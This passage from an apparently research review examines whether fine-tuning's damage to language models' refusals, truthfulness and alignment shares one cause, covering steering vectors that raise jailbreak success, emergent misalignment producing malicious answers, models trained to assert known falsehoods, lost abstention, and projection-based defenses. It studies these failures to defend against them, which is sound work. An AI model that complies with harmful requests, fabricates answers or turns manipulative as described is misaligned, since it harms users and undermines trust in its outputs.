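Even a large overlap would not make a trade-off inevitable, because a head's output has many dimensions, and falsehoods and refusals could depend on different ones. Mahmoud and colleagues' defense relies on this, since it tries to separate the two signals within the shared heads and protect only the one for refusal.

### Why harmless fine-tuning might weaken refusals

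The same argument could also explain refusal erosion. Fine-tuning on harmless questions rewards right answers, so it should weaken the heads that promote wrong ones. If those heads also support refusals, the refusals weaken too, even though none of the training examples involves a harmful request. This mechanism could account for the erosion that follows training on ordinary instructions or school mathematics, which the persona account does not explain well. However, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the heads in steering experiments, not in a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

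The explanation also suggests that a model should become more truthful as its refusals erode. When Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions with ordinary LoRA, its accuracy on such questions rose from 45.8% to 80.8% and its AdvBench ASR rose from 0.8% to 2.9%, as expected. But its TruthfulQA scores fell, from 34.8 to 33.2 on MC1 and from 52.8 to 50.3 on MC2. The view can be consistent with this result if different tasks involve different error-producing heads. It would then predict that refusal conflicts with performance on the training task, which is a much narrower claim than that refusal conflicts with truthfulness.

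### Shared components or general disturbance

Mahmoud and colleagues did not steer their model in random directions for comparison. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) did this with several other models in *The Rogue Scalpel* and found that random steering made the models comply with some harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Part of the rise in ASR may therefore be unrelated to truthfulness. Measuring how much would require steering the same model with random vectors of the same size.

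The effect of steering on refusals often depends on the direction, so general disturbance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward and away from traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination. When steering one way raised the attack success rate, steering the other way generally lowered it. Random damage should raise it both ways.

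They also compared each trait's vector with the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Under a jailbreak that dictated the opening of the model's answer, the more a vector pointed against refusal, the more it raised the ASR in five of the six models. In those five, the correlation between cosine similarity and the effect on ASR was between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

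In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, steering toward hallucination lowered the AdvBench ASR from 0.8% to 0.2%. This is consistent with a directional effect, but the difference is only about three prompts. A better test would use jailbreak prompts, so that the unsteered model gave enough unsafe answers to make a drop detectable.

If the effect depends on the angle between the vectors, truthfulness steering will weaken refusals only when its vector points partly against the refusal direction. Whether it does could vary with the model and with how researchers obtain the vector. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found this kind of variation in *SteeringSafety*, which tested five steering methods on three main models. Successfully reducing hallucination generally had few side effects. But steering Llama-3.1-8B against answers that conflict with a text in the prompt left it partly jailbroken,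 even when they applied the steering only to selected prompts. These mixed results are evidence against a universal trade-off.

Where steering does weaken refusals, it may be possible to remove the part of the vector responsible. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, did this by replacing a steering vector v with

v* = v − (r·v) r

and rescaling the result to the original length. Here r is a direction of length 1, so the formula removes whatever part of v lies along r. They learned r by training it to restore refusals of harmful requests, with limits on how far the intended effect of steering could change and on any rise in refusals of harmless requests.

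Li and Kasneci corrected vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Across several kinds of jailbreak, the original vectors raised the average ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the corrected ones brought it down to 2.3%. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the original vectors raised the ASR from 9.0% to 26.8%, and the corrected ones lowered it to 7.5%. Removing the standard refusal direction instead left it at 10.8% on Llama and 18.8% on Qwen. Li and Kasneci did not test truthfulness vectors, but their results show that a vector can damage refusals even when that damage isn't needed for its intended effect.

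Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, reject the idea of a conflict and treat factual errors and unsafe answers as forms of the same problem. They train a small external network to move a model's activations toward those of a reference. For safety, the reference is a model that has had alignment training, while for facts it is the original model given a prompt that includes the correct answer. They call any gap between the model and its reference "representational misalignment," a term that covers both failures even if they involve entirely different components. Correcting both would therefore show that the two goals are compatible, but not that they share a mechanism.

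### Why the studies disagree about the sign

Steering against hallucination weakened refusals in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment but strengthened them in Tang and colleagues'. Differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results. Mahmoud and colleagues steered a model with intact refusals while it was answering. Tang and colleagues steered during fine-tuning, where the gain in refusals may only have offset damage from the hallucination data.

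Tang and colleagues also steered the original models while those models were answering, which is much closer to what Mahmoud and colleagues did. But they measured only hallucination, sycophancy and coherence in those runs. Without the attack success rate (ASR), we can't tell whether the two studies really disagree.

The studies may also be dealing with different kinds of hallucination. The effect on refusals may depend on whether the truthful response is to answer or to decline, though neither study tested this. Reducing fabrication could strengthen refusals, because making up an answer and complying with a harmful request are both failures to decline. A model choosing between a correct fact and a popular misconception answers either way, and steering it toward the fact might even make it more willing to answer in general, including when a request is harmful.

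Some findings fit this hypothesis. Li and colleagues found that steering Qwen models with a vector pointing against the refusal direction also made them refuse fewer harmless prompts, so willingness to answer seems to change for both harmful and harmless requests. *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* reports that training models to express uncertainty or refuse improves truthfulness but often makes them less helpful, as one would expect if abstaining and refusing were related.

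Other findings count against it. Tang and colleagues' models refused much more strongly but still hallucinated at high rates, so better abstention can't easily explain the improvement. True answers in TruthfulQA also begin with a negation more often than false ones, so if steering picked up that difference in style, moving away from the false answers should have encouraged refusals.

Siu and colleagues' benchmark has data that could test this hypothesis directly. One part contains questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, with examples of a model guessing when it should abstain. Another pairs right and wrong answers to factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. Researchers could derive a vector from each part and steer the same model with each, using random vectors of the same size as a control. If the hypothesis is correct, steering toward abstention should lower the attack success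 rate, while steering toward correct facts should leave it unchanged or raise it.

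## The view that the harms have separate causes

On the third view, some of the falsehoods that follow fine-tuning come from forgetting and are unrelated to refusals or general conduct. A model can give a false answer because it refuses too rarely, but it can also do so because it has lost a fact, in which case there may be nothing wrong with its alignment. The best evidence comes from experiments in which training on true, harmless data made models less accurate on facts they already knew.

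### New facts and old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when fine-tuning introduces facts that are new to a model. To find out which questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer correctly, they asked it each one ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. They recorded its most probable answer each time, along with 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They classed a fact as "highly known" if the most probable answer was right every time, and "unknown" if none of the answers was right, including the sampled ones. For example, the founder of Science of Mind was highly known, and the location of a place called Benedict was unknown. Two intermediate categories covered the remaining facts.

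They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm until it had learned many of them. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four points. Training on unknown facts alone was far more damaging. Accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

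Gekhman and colleagues found that errors also rose on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without knowing them, and didn't conclude that its memory was at fault. Such a habit would be closer to a failure of honesty than of memory. But the harm was smaller on the new kinds of question, where the coefficient of U was −3.0, compared with −8.3 on the kinds in the training data. A completely general habit of guessing doesn't easily explain that difference.

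### Three explanations for the forgetting

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) returned to this experiment to look for the cause. They sorted facts in much the same way but kept only the highly known and unknown ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 of each and held back other highly known facts for testing. They measured factual forgetting by the model's wrong answers about these held-out facts.

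The model learned the question format in the first one or two passes, and its accuracy on held-out facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When trained on known facts only, the model finished at 95.8%. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, finished 11 to 12 points lower with the mixture than with known facts only. Learning new facts therefore caused the forgetting, rather than fine-tuning on questions and answers alone.

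The same was true of facts the model knew less firmly and got right only with some sets of examples. The mixture cut accuracy on these from about 64% to 43%, while training on highly known facts alone left it near 60%. Weakly known facts, which the model could produce only in random samples, were an exception. The mixture cut accuracy on them only from about 16% to 14%, but training on highly known facts alone cut it to 4–5%, so even training that adds no new facts can make some old ones harder to retrieve.

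Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the main result:

- **An answering habit.** Every training example rewards an answer, including those the model has no basis for, so the model learns to guess. The damage should then be similar for any set of unknown facts.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts compete with old ones for space. The damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts broadly.
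- **Interference.** New facts disturb old ones whose internal representations are similar. The damage should depend on that similarity.

To separate them, the team invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena," from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee." The task was always to say which country a place is in, and the model learned every invented fact in both conditions. With a million names built from real ones, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4 points for any number of facts from a thousand to a million.

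Limited capacity can't easily explain this gap, because the model stored a million facts in both cases. A general answering habit can't either, because both sets trained the model equally hard to answer questions about places it didn't know. The answers assigned to the places mattered little. When invented countries or random labels replaced the real countries, name-like places still caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting and random identifiers about 4.

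The team also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens in name-like place names with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's representations of each kind of name resembled those of real cities. They then trained it on 10,000 facts for each kind.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
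| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose steadily with similarity, which strongly supports interference but doesn't entirely rule out a learned habit. A model trained to name countries for unfamiliar towns might learn to guess whenever it sees a town-like name. That habit would affect questions about Milan more than a habit of guessing about random codes would.

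Shared wording probably matters as well as shared names. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on the birth years, degrees and universities of invented people. Learning new facts shifted the models' attention from the person's name in a question toward the words around it. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on test questions that shared most of their wording with the training task and by 6 or 7 points on questions worded differently, while similarity of meaning had little effect.

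Dang and colleagues' invented people all had ordinary-looking names. The random identifiers did little damage even though they appeared in the same question as the real places, so shared wording may spread errors mainly when the names also look alike.

Supporters of a single cause can point out that misconduct follows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found that misaligned models gave more evil answers to prompts that resembled their training data. But most of what a model learns in fine-tuning probably affects similar inputs more than dissimilar ones, so two kinds of damage can spread in the same way even if they have separate causes.

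### Memory as a set of overlapping associations

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's knowledge as an associative memory, which links a representation of each subject, called its key, to an answer. To answer a question, the model scores every possible answer for that subject's key and gives the one with the highest score. When training teaches the model that a new subject has answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject changes by approximately

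η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, u_y and u_a are the vectors for the two answers, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probability for each answer. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the keys of the new and old subjects. If it is close to zero, the new fact barely affects the old one.

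Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives Italy a score of 1.00 and Greece a score of 0.50 for Milan. If the model then learns that an invented place is in Greece, Greece's score rises by 0.70 for that place and by 0.70 times the overlap for Milan. For simplicity, Italy's score stays the same.

| New fact | Overlap with Milan | Greece's score for Milan | Answer for Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
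| None | n/a | 0.50 | Italy |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | 0.1 | 0.57 | Italy |
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.8 | 1.06 | Greece |

The model hasn't become less honest in the last row. It still gives the highest-scoring answer, but a neighboring fact has changed the scores.

With many new facts, these effects add up. Under some simplifying assumptions, the risk to an old fact rises with

S = M × (average squared overlap)

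where M is the number of new facts. The risk is lower if the right answer started far ahead of its rivals. This fits the larger loss of accuracy on facts that the model knew less firmly.

The formula correctly ranks the four kinds of name when each has 10,000 facts, but it does worse when the number of facts also varies. If the true overlap between random identifiers and real cities is 0.45, a million identifiers give an S of at least 200,000. S can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, since no overlap is greater than 1, yet these places caused more forgetting. Much of the measured similarity may come from features that all text shares and that aren't used to retrieve a country. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it is safest to use it that way.

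"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then finished with a batch of known ones, which made up 20% of the training data. Accuracy recovered almost to the level of a model trained only on known facts, even though the test facts weren't in the batch. The model had apparently kept many of the old facts but lost its ability to retrieve them.

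### Whether refusals depend on the same process

Neither study measured refusals, so anyone arguing for separate causes has to combine results from different models. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. The net loss is only about six questions, but the fall from the peak is larger. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, can apparently both weaken refusals and reduce factual accuracy.

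The damage may have more than one cause, because refusals also weaken when there is little new to memorize. *RefusalGuard* found that refusals eroded after training on school mathematics, which teaches method more than facts. If refusals still eroded in a model trained only on facts it already knew well, interference between facts could not be the reason. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities prevented most of the forgetting. If refusals continued to erode while the penalty did this, a single model would show one harm largely without the other.

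Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Knowingly Wrong* that emergent misalignment doesn't require a loss of knowledge. They trained 12 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each to state a false outcome for a different recent event whose true outcome the model had already learned. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate how strongly each copy still represented the true outcome as true. All the copies stated the falsehood, but those that still represented the truth most strongly gave the most misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96, although one fact, about Pluto, didn't fit the pattern. Copies in which the false outcome had fully replaced the true one were the least misaligned.

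The team also trained copies on descriptions of a world in which the false outcome was true, instead of instructing them to assert it. These copies represented the falsehood as true more fully than the instructed copies did, but they were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. If lost knowledge caused misalignment, they should have been more misaligned.

Twelve facts and one main model are a small basis for a general rule, and deliberately replacing a fact is different from losing one by accident. The way the data presented the falsehood also mattered, even when the probe measured similar levels of belief. Still, the result agrees with Betley and colleagues' observation that misaligned models seemed to keep their knowledge. Both findings are compatible with the single-mechanism view if it is limited to dishonesty and no longer includes factual forgetting.

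### The order in which the harms appear

If one change inside the model caused both hallucination and malice, one might expect them to develop together. In the ICLR workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tracked both during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and mathematical data, each in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. Every two training steps, they saved a copy of the model and had GPT-4.1-mini score its answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for "evil," meaning an intent to harm or manipulate.

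With the misaligned medical data, hallucination rose almost at once and peaked at about 95, while evil peaked at about 40. Park and colleagues report that hallucination came 18 to 22 checkpoints (roughly 40 training steps) before evil. That gap can't be measured from when each began to rise, because they also report that evil began to rise at steps 14 to 16, only seven or eight checkpoints into training. The order seems clear, but the length of the lag depends on which points on the two curves are compared.

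After training on the mathematical data, the model became much less reliable without becoming malicious: its hallucination score passed 60 while its evil score stayed below 1. This result is more useful to the separate-causes view than a delay, which alone would only show that one harm takes longer to develop.

A single mechanism is still a reasonable explanation, because one internal change could produce fabrication when it is small and malice only when it is large. In that case, the mathematical data may not have changed the model enough to produce malice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with mild errors to more than 60% with the most absurd ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the rigidity of formal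 reasoning keeps malice out of models trained on mathematics, but these results show that this can't be true in general. The two studies used models of different sizes and different tests, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

The workshop study also provides little evidence about memory. Its hallucination score measures a tendency to make up facts or ungrounded claims, and the researchers didn't check whether the model knew the right answers before training. Their explanation is that alignment training suppresses both fabrication and malice, and that fine-tuning undoes the suppression of fabrication more easily. If so, both harms are losses of alignment, even though they develop at different speeds.

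### Lost abstention as a possible exception

The case for a separate cause is therefore much stronger for factual forgetting than for fabrication. Alignment training usually teaches models to abstain when they don't know the answer. A model that invents an answer to a question it could never answer has failed to abstain, but it hasn't forgotten anything. Fabrication could therefore share a cause with refusal erosion even if forgetting does not.

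Several results suggest that fine-tuning changes how readily a model answers, as well as its memory. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pre-trained Qwen3 model on ordinary instructions and varied only how many of the factual claims in the target answers the model already knew. Each version of the data contained the same 302 examples of declining to answer. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

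| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Claims supported by evidence, when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Training on unfamiliar claims almost eliminated abstention, despite the examples of declining to answer. Nearly the whole effect appeared when half the claims were unfamiliar. A learned habit of answering explains why a model would stop declining, but interference between similar facts doesn't obviously do so. The experiment shows how fine-tuning can teach a poor habit, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning destroys a good one, because the initial model had received no alignment training.

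For models that did abstain at the start, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, found that learning new facts could reduce abstention to zero. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that about 60 further training steps restored much of a fine-tuned model's honesty. This quick recovery suggests that such a model can still identify what it doesn't know. But it doesn't show that losing abstention differs from forgetting facts, since forgotten facts can also come back after a little training.

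An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows that the two problems can be closely connected. They replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know." Accuracy on the questions the model answered then stayed at 61.8% however long training continued, while with the original answers it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The change removed the reward for guessing, but it also removed the new facts that could interfere with old ones, so either could explain the result. Training on the random identifiers could help separate the two explanations, because it adds new facts with almost no forgetting. If a model trained this way kept its old knowledge but stopped abstaining on unfamiliar questions, the loss of abstention would need its own explanation. Refusals could be tested in the same model.

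Most hallucination scores can't distinguish lost knowledge from a reduced tendency to abstain. In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, the hallucination rate excludes questions that the model declines to answer. The rate rises if the model gets a fact wrong that it used to get right, and it can rise just as much if the model wrongly answers a question it used to decline. A defense that lowers such a rate may have preserved the model's knowledge, its tendency to abstain, or both.

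## What shared protection can and cannot prove

If a defense prevented fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals, reducing its truthfulness, and causing emergent misalignment, that would not prove that the three harms have one cause, because one remedy can prevent several unrelated problems. Jin and colleagues inferred a common cause when remedies for hallucination also reduced jailbreaks. But a refrigerator slows the spoiling of both milk and cooking oil, although bacteria sour the milk and oxygen turns the oil rancid. Canceling the fine-tuning would also prevent all three harms without explaining why they occur.

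### Shared protection as evidence

Shared protection is strong evidence for a common mechanism only if it would be surprising without one. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

LR = P(shared protection | common mechanism) / P(shared protection | no common mechanism)

The updated odds of a common mechanism are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the example starts with a 50% probability of a common mechanism, or even odds.

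| Defense | P if common mechanism | P if none | LR | Belief if all harms shrink | Belief if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General constraint | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Targeted defense | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 31% |

A general constraint limits all change to the model, so it will probably protect everything whether or not the harms are related. Its success is therefore very weak evidence that they share a mechanism. A targeted defense would rarely preserve truthfulness by accident, so its success is much stronger evidence. Even if a common mechanism exists, a targeted defense has only a 0.6 chance of preserving truthfulness, because it may guard the wrong part of the model. The refusal direction, for instance, seems too narrow to account for all three harms.

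Repeating a weak test doesn't help much. If five general constraints all succeeded, they would probably do so for the same reason, so the fifth success would add very little to the first. The belief would rise to 64% only if each success counted as independent evidence.

### Other explanations for shared protection

The figure of 0.1 is based on the assumption that the experiment has no flaw that would make a targeted defense appear to protect everything, but several flaws could have this effect.

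**The model learned less.** Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Across the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, this copy had already learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%). With medical data, stopping early also avoided untruthfulness in 67% of cases. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance. Training less or more slowly can therefore prevent more than one harm without protecting any particular mechanism. A defense that slows learning should at least do better than stopping early.

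Models trained for the same length of time may not learn the same amount. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares defenses after 20 passes over 1,000 examples, which is long enough to challenge all of them. But a model whose defense restrains its weights may still learn less from those passes than a model trained the ordinary way. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, found signs of this with LISA, an existing defense. LISA reduced harmful answers from 92.5% to 58.5% in a small Llama model, but the model's ordinary answers also became less similar to the reference answers it was supposed to learn.

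Bhatt and colleagues' own method reduced both harmful answers and hallucinations, but they trained for safety and truthfulness in separate experiments, with a different feedback signal for each. Their results show that the method can address either problem, without showing that addressing one also prevents the other.

**The model refuses more or has become incoherent.** Like over-refusal, incoherence can make a model look both safer and more truthful if the scoring drops incoherent answers. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers by an average of 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 23 in Ministral-3-14B. The remaining answers may come from easier questions, so the team recalculated the scores using only items that it could score both before and after fine-tuning. The results hardly changed, but tests of defenses need the same check.

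A test can't show that a defense preserves truthfulness if fine-tuning without the defense doesn't reduce it. None of Domingues and colleagues' 13 harmful datasets had much effect on Qwen3.8-27B, whose average rate of misaligned behavior went from 13.5% to 13.7%. Almost any defense would therefore appear to work on this model. They suggest that LoRA may have had little influence on the model because LoRA couldn't reach some of the components that pass information between tokens. Harmless data pose a similar problem. When the team trained models on good answers to the same prompts, hallucination rose by only about 3% of the possible increase, which left little for a defense to prevent.

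*Position* reports misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for identical answers, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted as misaligned. A defended model could therefore look safer than a published baseline that was scored differently, even if the defense had no effect.

Even a modest chance of such a flaw weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the experiment has a flaw that would make all three harms appear to shrink 90% of the time, regardless of cause. For the targeted defense, the probability of apparent shared protection becomes 0.69 with a common mechanism and 0.34 without one. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 2, and the final probability of a common mechanism falls from 86% to 67%.

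### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer how the mind is organized from the effects of brain damage. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, they call the result a single dissociation. It suggests that the abilities are at least partly independent, but the impaired one may just be harder. For example, a person who can still add after a mild injury but can no longer do long division doesn't necessarily have a separate brain region for each.

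A double dissociation requires a second injury with the opposite effect. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example: damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, because the harder ability would then fail first after either injury.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof of what such a pattern rules out. Applied to fine-tuning, it starts by supposing that refusals R and truthfulness T both depend only on the condition p of one mechanism:

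R = f(p) and T = g(p)

Neither score may fall when p rises. Now suppose two defenses give these invented results:

| | Harmful requests refused | Known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 95% | 70% |
| Defense B | 75% | 90% |

No single p can explain the results, because p would have to be higher under defense A to account for the refusals and higher under defense B to account for the facts.

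The proof rules out a single mechanism as the only influence on both scores, but not a shared mechanism combined with separate influences on each. A double dissociation also doesn't prove that the two abilities have separate components. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can arise in distributed systems, including artificial neural networks, without components that are separable in any strong sense.

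Patients also differ in ways that complicate comparisons. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) lists age, education, and the size and cause of the injury among the factors researchers need to control. Language models are easier to compare because researchers can damage identical copies of one model and give them all the same tests.

When Orgad and colleagues set at most about 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, the model became much less able to write harmful answers, but its ability to refuse stayed intact. Zeroing a different set of weights impaired refusal without impairing its ability to write harmful answers. So even within safety, refusing a harmful request and being able to carry it out depend on largely different weights.

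They also found a single dissociation that bears more directly on the three harms. Removing the weights behind harmful answers before fine-tuning didn't reduce emergent misalignment, but removing another small set did, and the model could still learn its narrow task. Removing the first set strongly affected harmful answers, so a weak intervention probably doesn't explain why misalignment didn't fall. The team couldn't separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities in this way, so the method can't easily show whether damage to facts and damage to refusals have separate causes.

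Models can also become less likely to refuse while their hallucination rates change little. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) reports this in six models, whose hallucination rates rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA and fell by 1.7 on a summarization test.

### Weak doses and strong ones

Refusals and truthfulness may depend on the same mechanism even if a defense preserves only refusals, because the defense may be too weak to protect both. Suppose refusals survive if half of the mechanism remains intact, while truthfulness needs 80%. A defense that preserves 60% would protect only refusals.

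Schreiber and Goldstein's early stopping shows why the amount of harmful training matters too. A test halfway through training could find that the model had learned the task without becoming misaligned, while a test at the end could find both learning and misalignment. To distinguish a real separation from a weakly applied defense, researchers need to test the defense at several strengths. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with preventative steering, for example, most of the gain in refusals came at strengths that barely reduced hallucination. That result could come from one mechanism with two thresholds or from two mechanisms. Testing at greater strengths would help distinguish these explanations only until the model became incoherent or stopped learning its task.

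Comparing different defenses avoids some of this difficulty. If refusals and truthfulness both depend only on p, and refusals always rise with p, then two defenses that preserve refusals equally well must also preserve truthfulness equally well, whatever their strengths. If one preserves many more facts than the other, something besides p must affect truthfulness. The comparison works only when refusal rates are below 100%, since two models that refuse every harmful request could still have different values of p.

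Differences in dose can also make separate harms look related. Domingues and colleagues looked for patterns in how eight kinds of misbehavior changed across their models and datasets. They subtracted each dataset's average, so the remaining variation came from differences between models. A single factor explained 77.5% of that variation, and all eight behaviors increased with it. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average increase in all eight, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed in any. A common mechanism could explain this pattern, but some models may just change more than others under the same training, which would make all eight behaviors rise together even if their causes were separate.

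### What each view predicts

The three views differ mainly in what they predict for targeted defenses.

| View | Targeted defense | General constraint |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | All three harms shrink, if the defense covers the shared mechanism | All three harms shrink |
| Shared components that pull against each other | Refusals survive, but truthfulness doesn't improve and may get worse | Refusals and truthfulness both stay near their original levels |
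| Separate causes | Refusals survive, but factual forgetting and emergent misalignment continue | All three harms shrink, possibly at different strengths |

The three views predict such similar results for general constraints that success with one can hardly favor any view. The second view makes no clear prediction about emergent misalignment, but its prediction about truthfulness is the most distinctive. If a targeted defense leaves a model *less* truthful than ordinary fine-tuning does, neither of the other views readily explains the result, though researchers would first have to rule out over-refusal. A defense that separates the refusal signal from the falsehood signal within the same components, as Mahmoud and colleagues attempt, could protect both refusal and truthfulness without contradicting the second view.

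When a targeted defense protects only refusals, it is harder to tell whether the harms to safety and truthfulness have separate causes or share a mechanism that the defense missed. Scoring factual forgetting and abstention separately would help, because a defense might preserve both refusals and abstention but not factual memory.

### The deciding experiment

A decisive test would start with one model and one dataset that produces all three harms. Llama-3.3-70B is a promising candidate. Across Domingues and colleagues' datasets, its hallucination rate rose by an average of 33 percentage points and its rate of dangerous content by 26, while its general abilities fell by less than two points. Researchers would still need to confirm that their chosen dataset made the model lose factual knowledge. They should also avoid mixing different kinds of data, such as insecure code and new facts, because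 each might cause a different harm.

They would then fine-tune copies of the model with no defense, with several targeted defenses and with several general constraints. A version of each targeted defense that guards randomly chosen components would be an especially useful control, as would ordinary fine-tuning stopped early. The researchers would need to test each defense at several strengths so that they could compare models that had learned the task equally well, such as those that reached 90% of the undefended model's improvement on new examples. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

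The same judge would score every model for harmful compliance, misaligned answers to innocent questions, and coherence. Truthfulness would require separate tests of factual forgetting and abstention. The researchers would also count refusals of harmless requests.

If a targeted defense reduced all three harms, the researchers would still need to test whether the component it guards was responsible. *Position* argues that claims about why a behavior occurs require interventions and tests of other explanations, since correlations are not enough. For example, researchers could replace the guarded weights in the defended model with those from the undefended model and leave everything else unchanged. If the guarded weights provide the protection, all three harms should return. If only the refusals weaken, something else was protecting truthfulness.

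The reverse exchange would put the guarded weights into the undefended model. If all three harms shrank, the guarded weights would be enough to protect an otherwise damaged model. Exchanging the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether mixing two models causes such changes by itself. Orgad and colleagues used a similar control when they removed weights. Removing randomly chosen weights or the next most important ones didn't have the same effect as removing the selected ones. They caution that their method shows only that the selected weights are necessary, since a model can't function with those weights alone.

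No 2026 study appears to have run this experiment. Domingues and colleagues come closest, because they trained all their models the same way and scored each behavior separately, but they didn't test any defenses.

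## Defenses that guard the parts of the model tied to refusal

To build a targeted defense, researchers decide which part of the model produces refusals, then keep fine-tuning from changing that part while leaving the rest free to learn the new task. That part may be a direction in the gradients, a subspace of the weights, the features a layer computes for harmful prompts, or a short list of words. The most direct evidence on truthfulness comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who applied several of these defenses to the same models and scored the resulting models on TruthfulQA.

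### How projection affects a second direction

Most of these defenses rely on projection, which removes from a training step whatever part of it lies along a protected direction. If u is the step that fine-tuning would take and r is a refusal direction of length 1, the projected step is

u′ = u − (u·r) r

The new step has no component along r. Its movement along any other direction t, such as one for truthfulness, also changes:

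u′·t = u·t − (u·r)(r·t)

The last term, the side effect of guarding refusals, depends on how far the original step moved along the refusal direction and how much that direction overlaps with the truthfulness direction. Suppose r = (1, 0) points toward more refusals and t = (0.6, 0.8) points toward more truthful answers. Their overlap, r·t, is 0.6.

| Original step | Effect on refusals | Movement toward truthfulness | Projected step | Movement toward truthfulness |
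|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | strengthens | 5 | (0, 4) | 3.2 |
| (−3, 4) | weakens | 1.4 | (0, 4) | 3.2 |

Projection lowers truthfulness by 1.8 units in the first row and raises it by 1.8 in the second. Whether this counts as protection also depends on what t represents. If movement in either direction disturbs stored facts, the smaller movement is better, so projection helps in the first row and hurts in the second.

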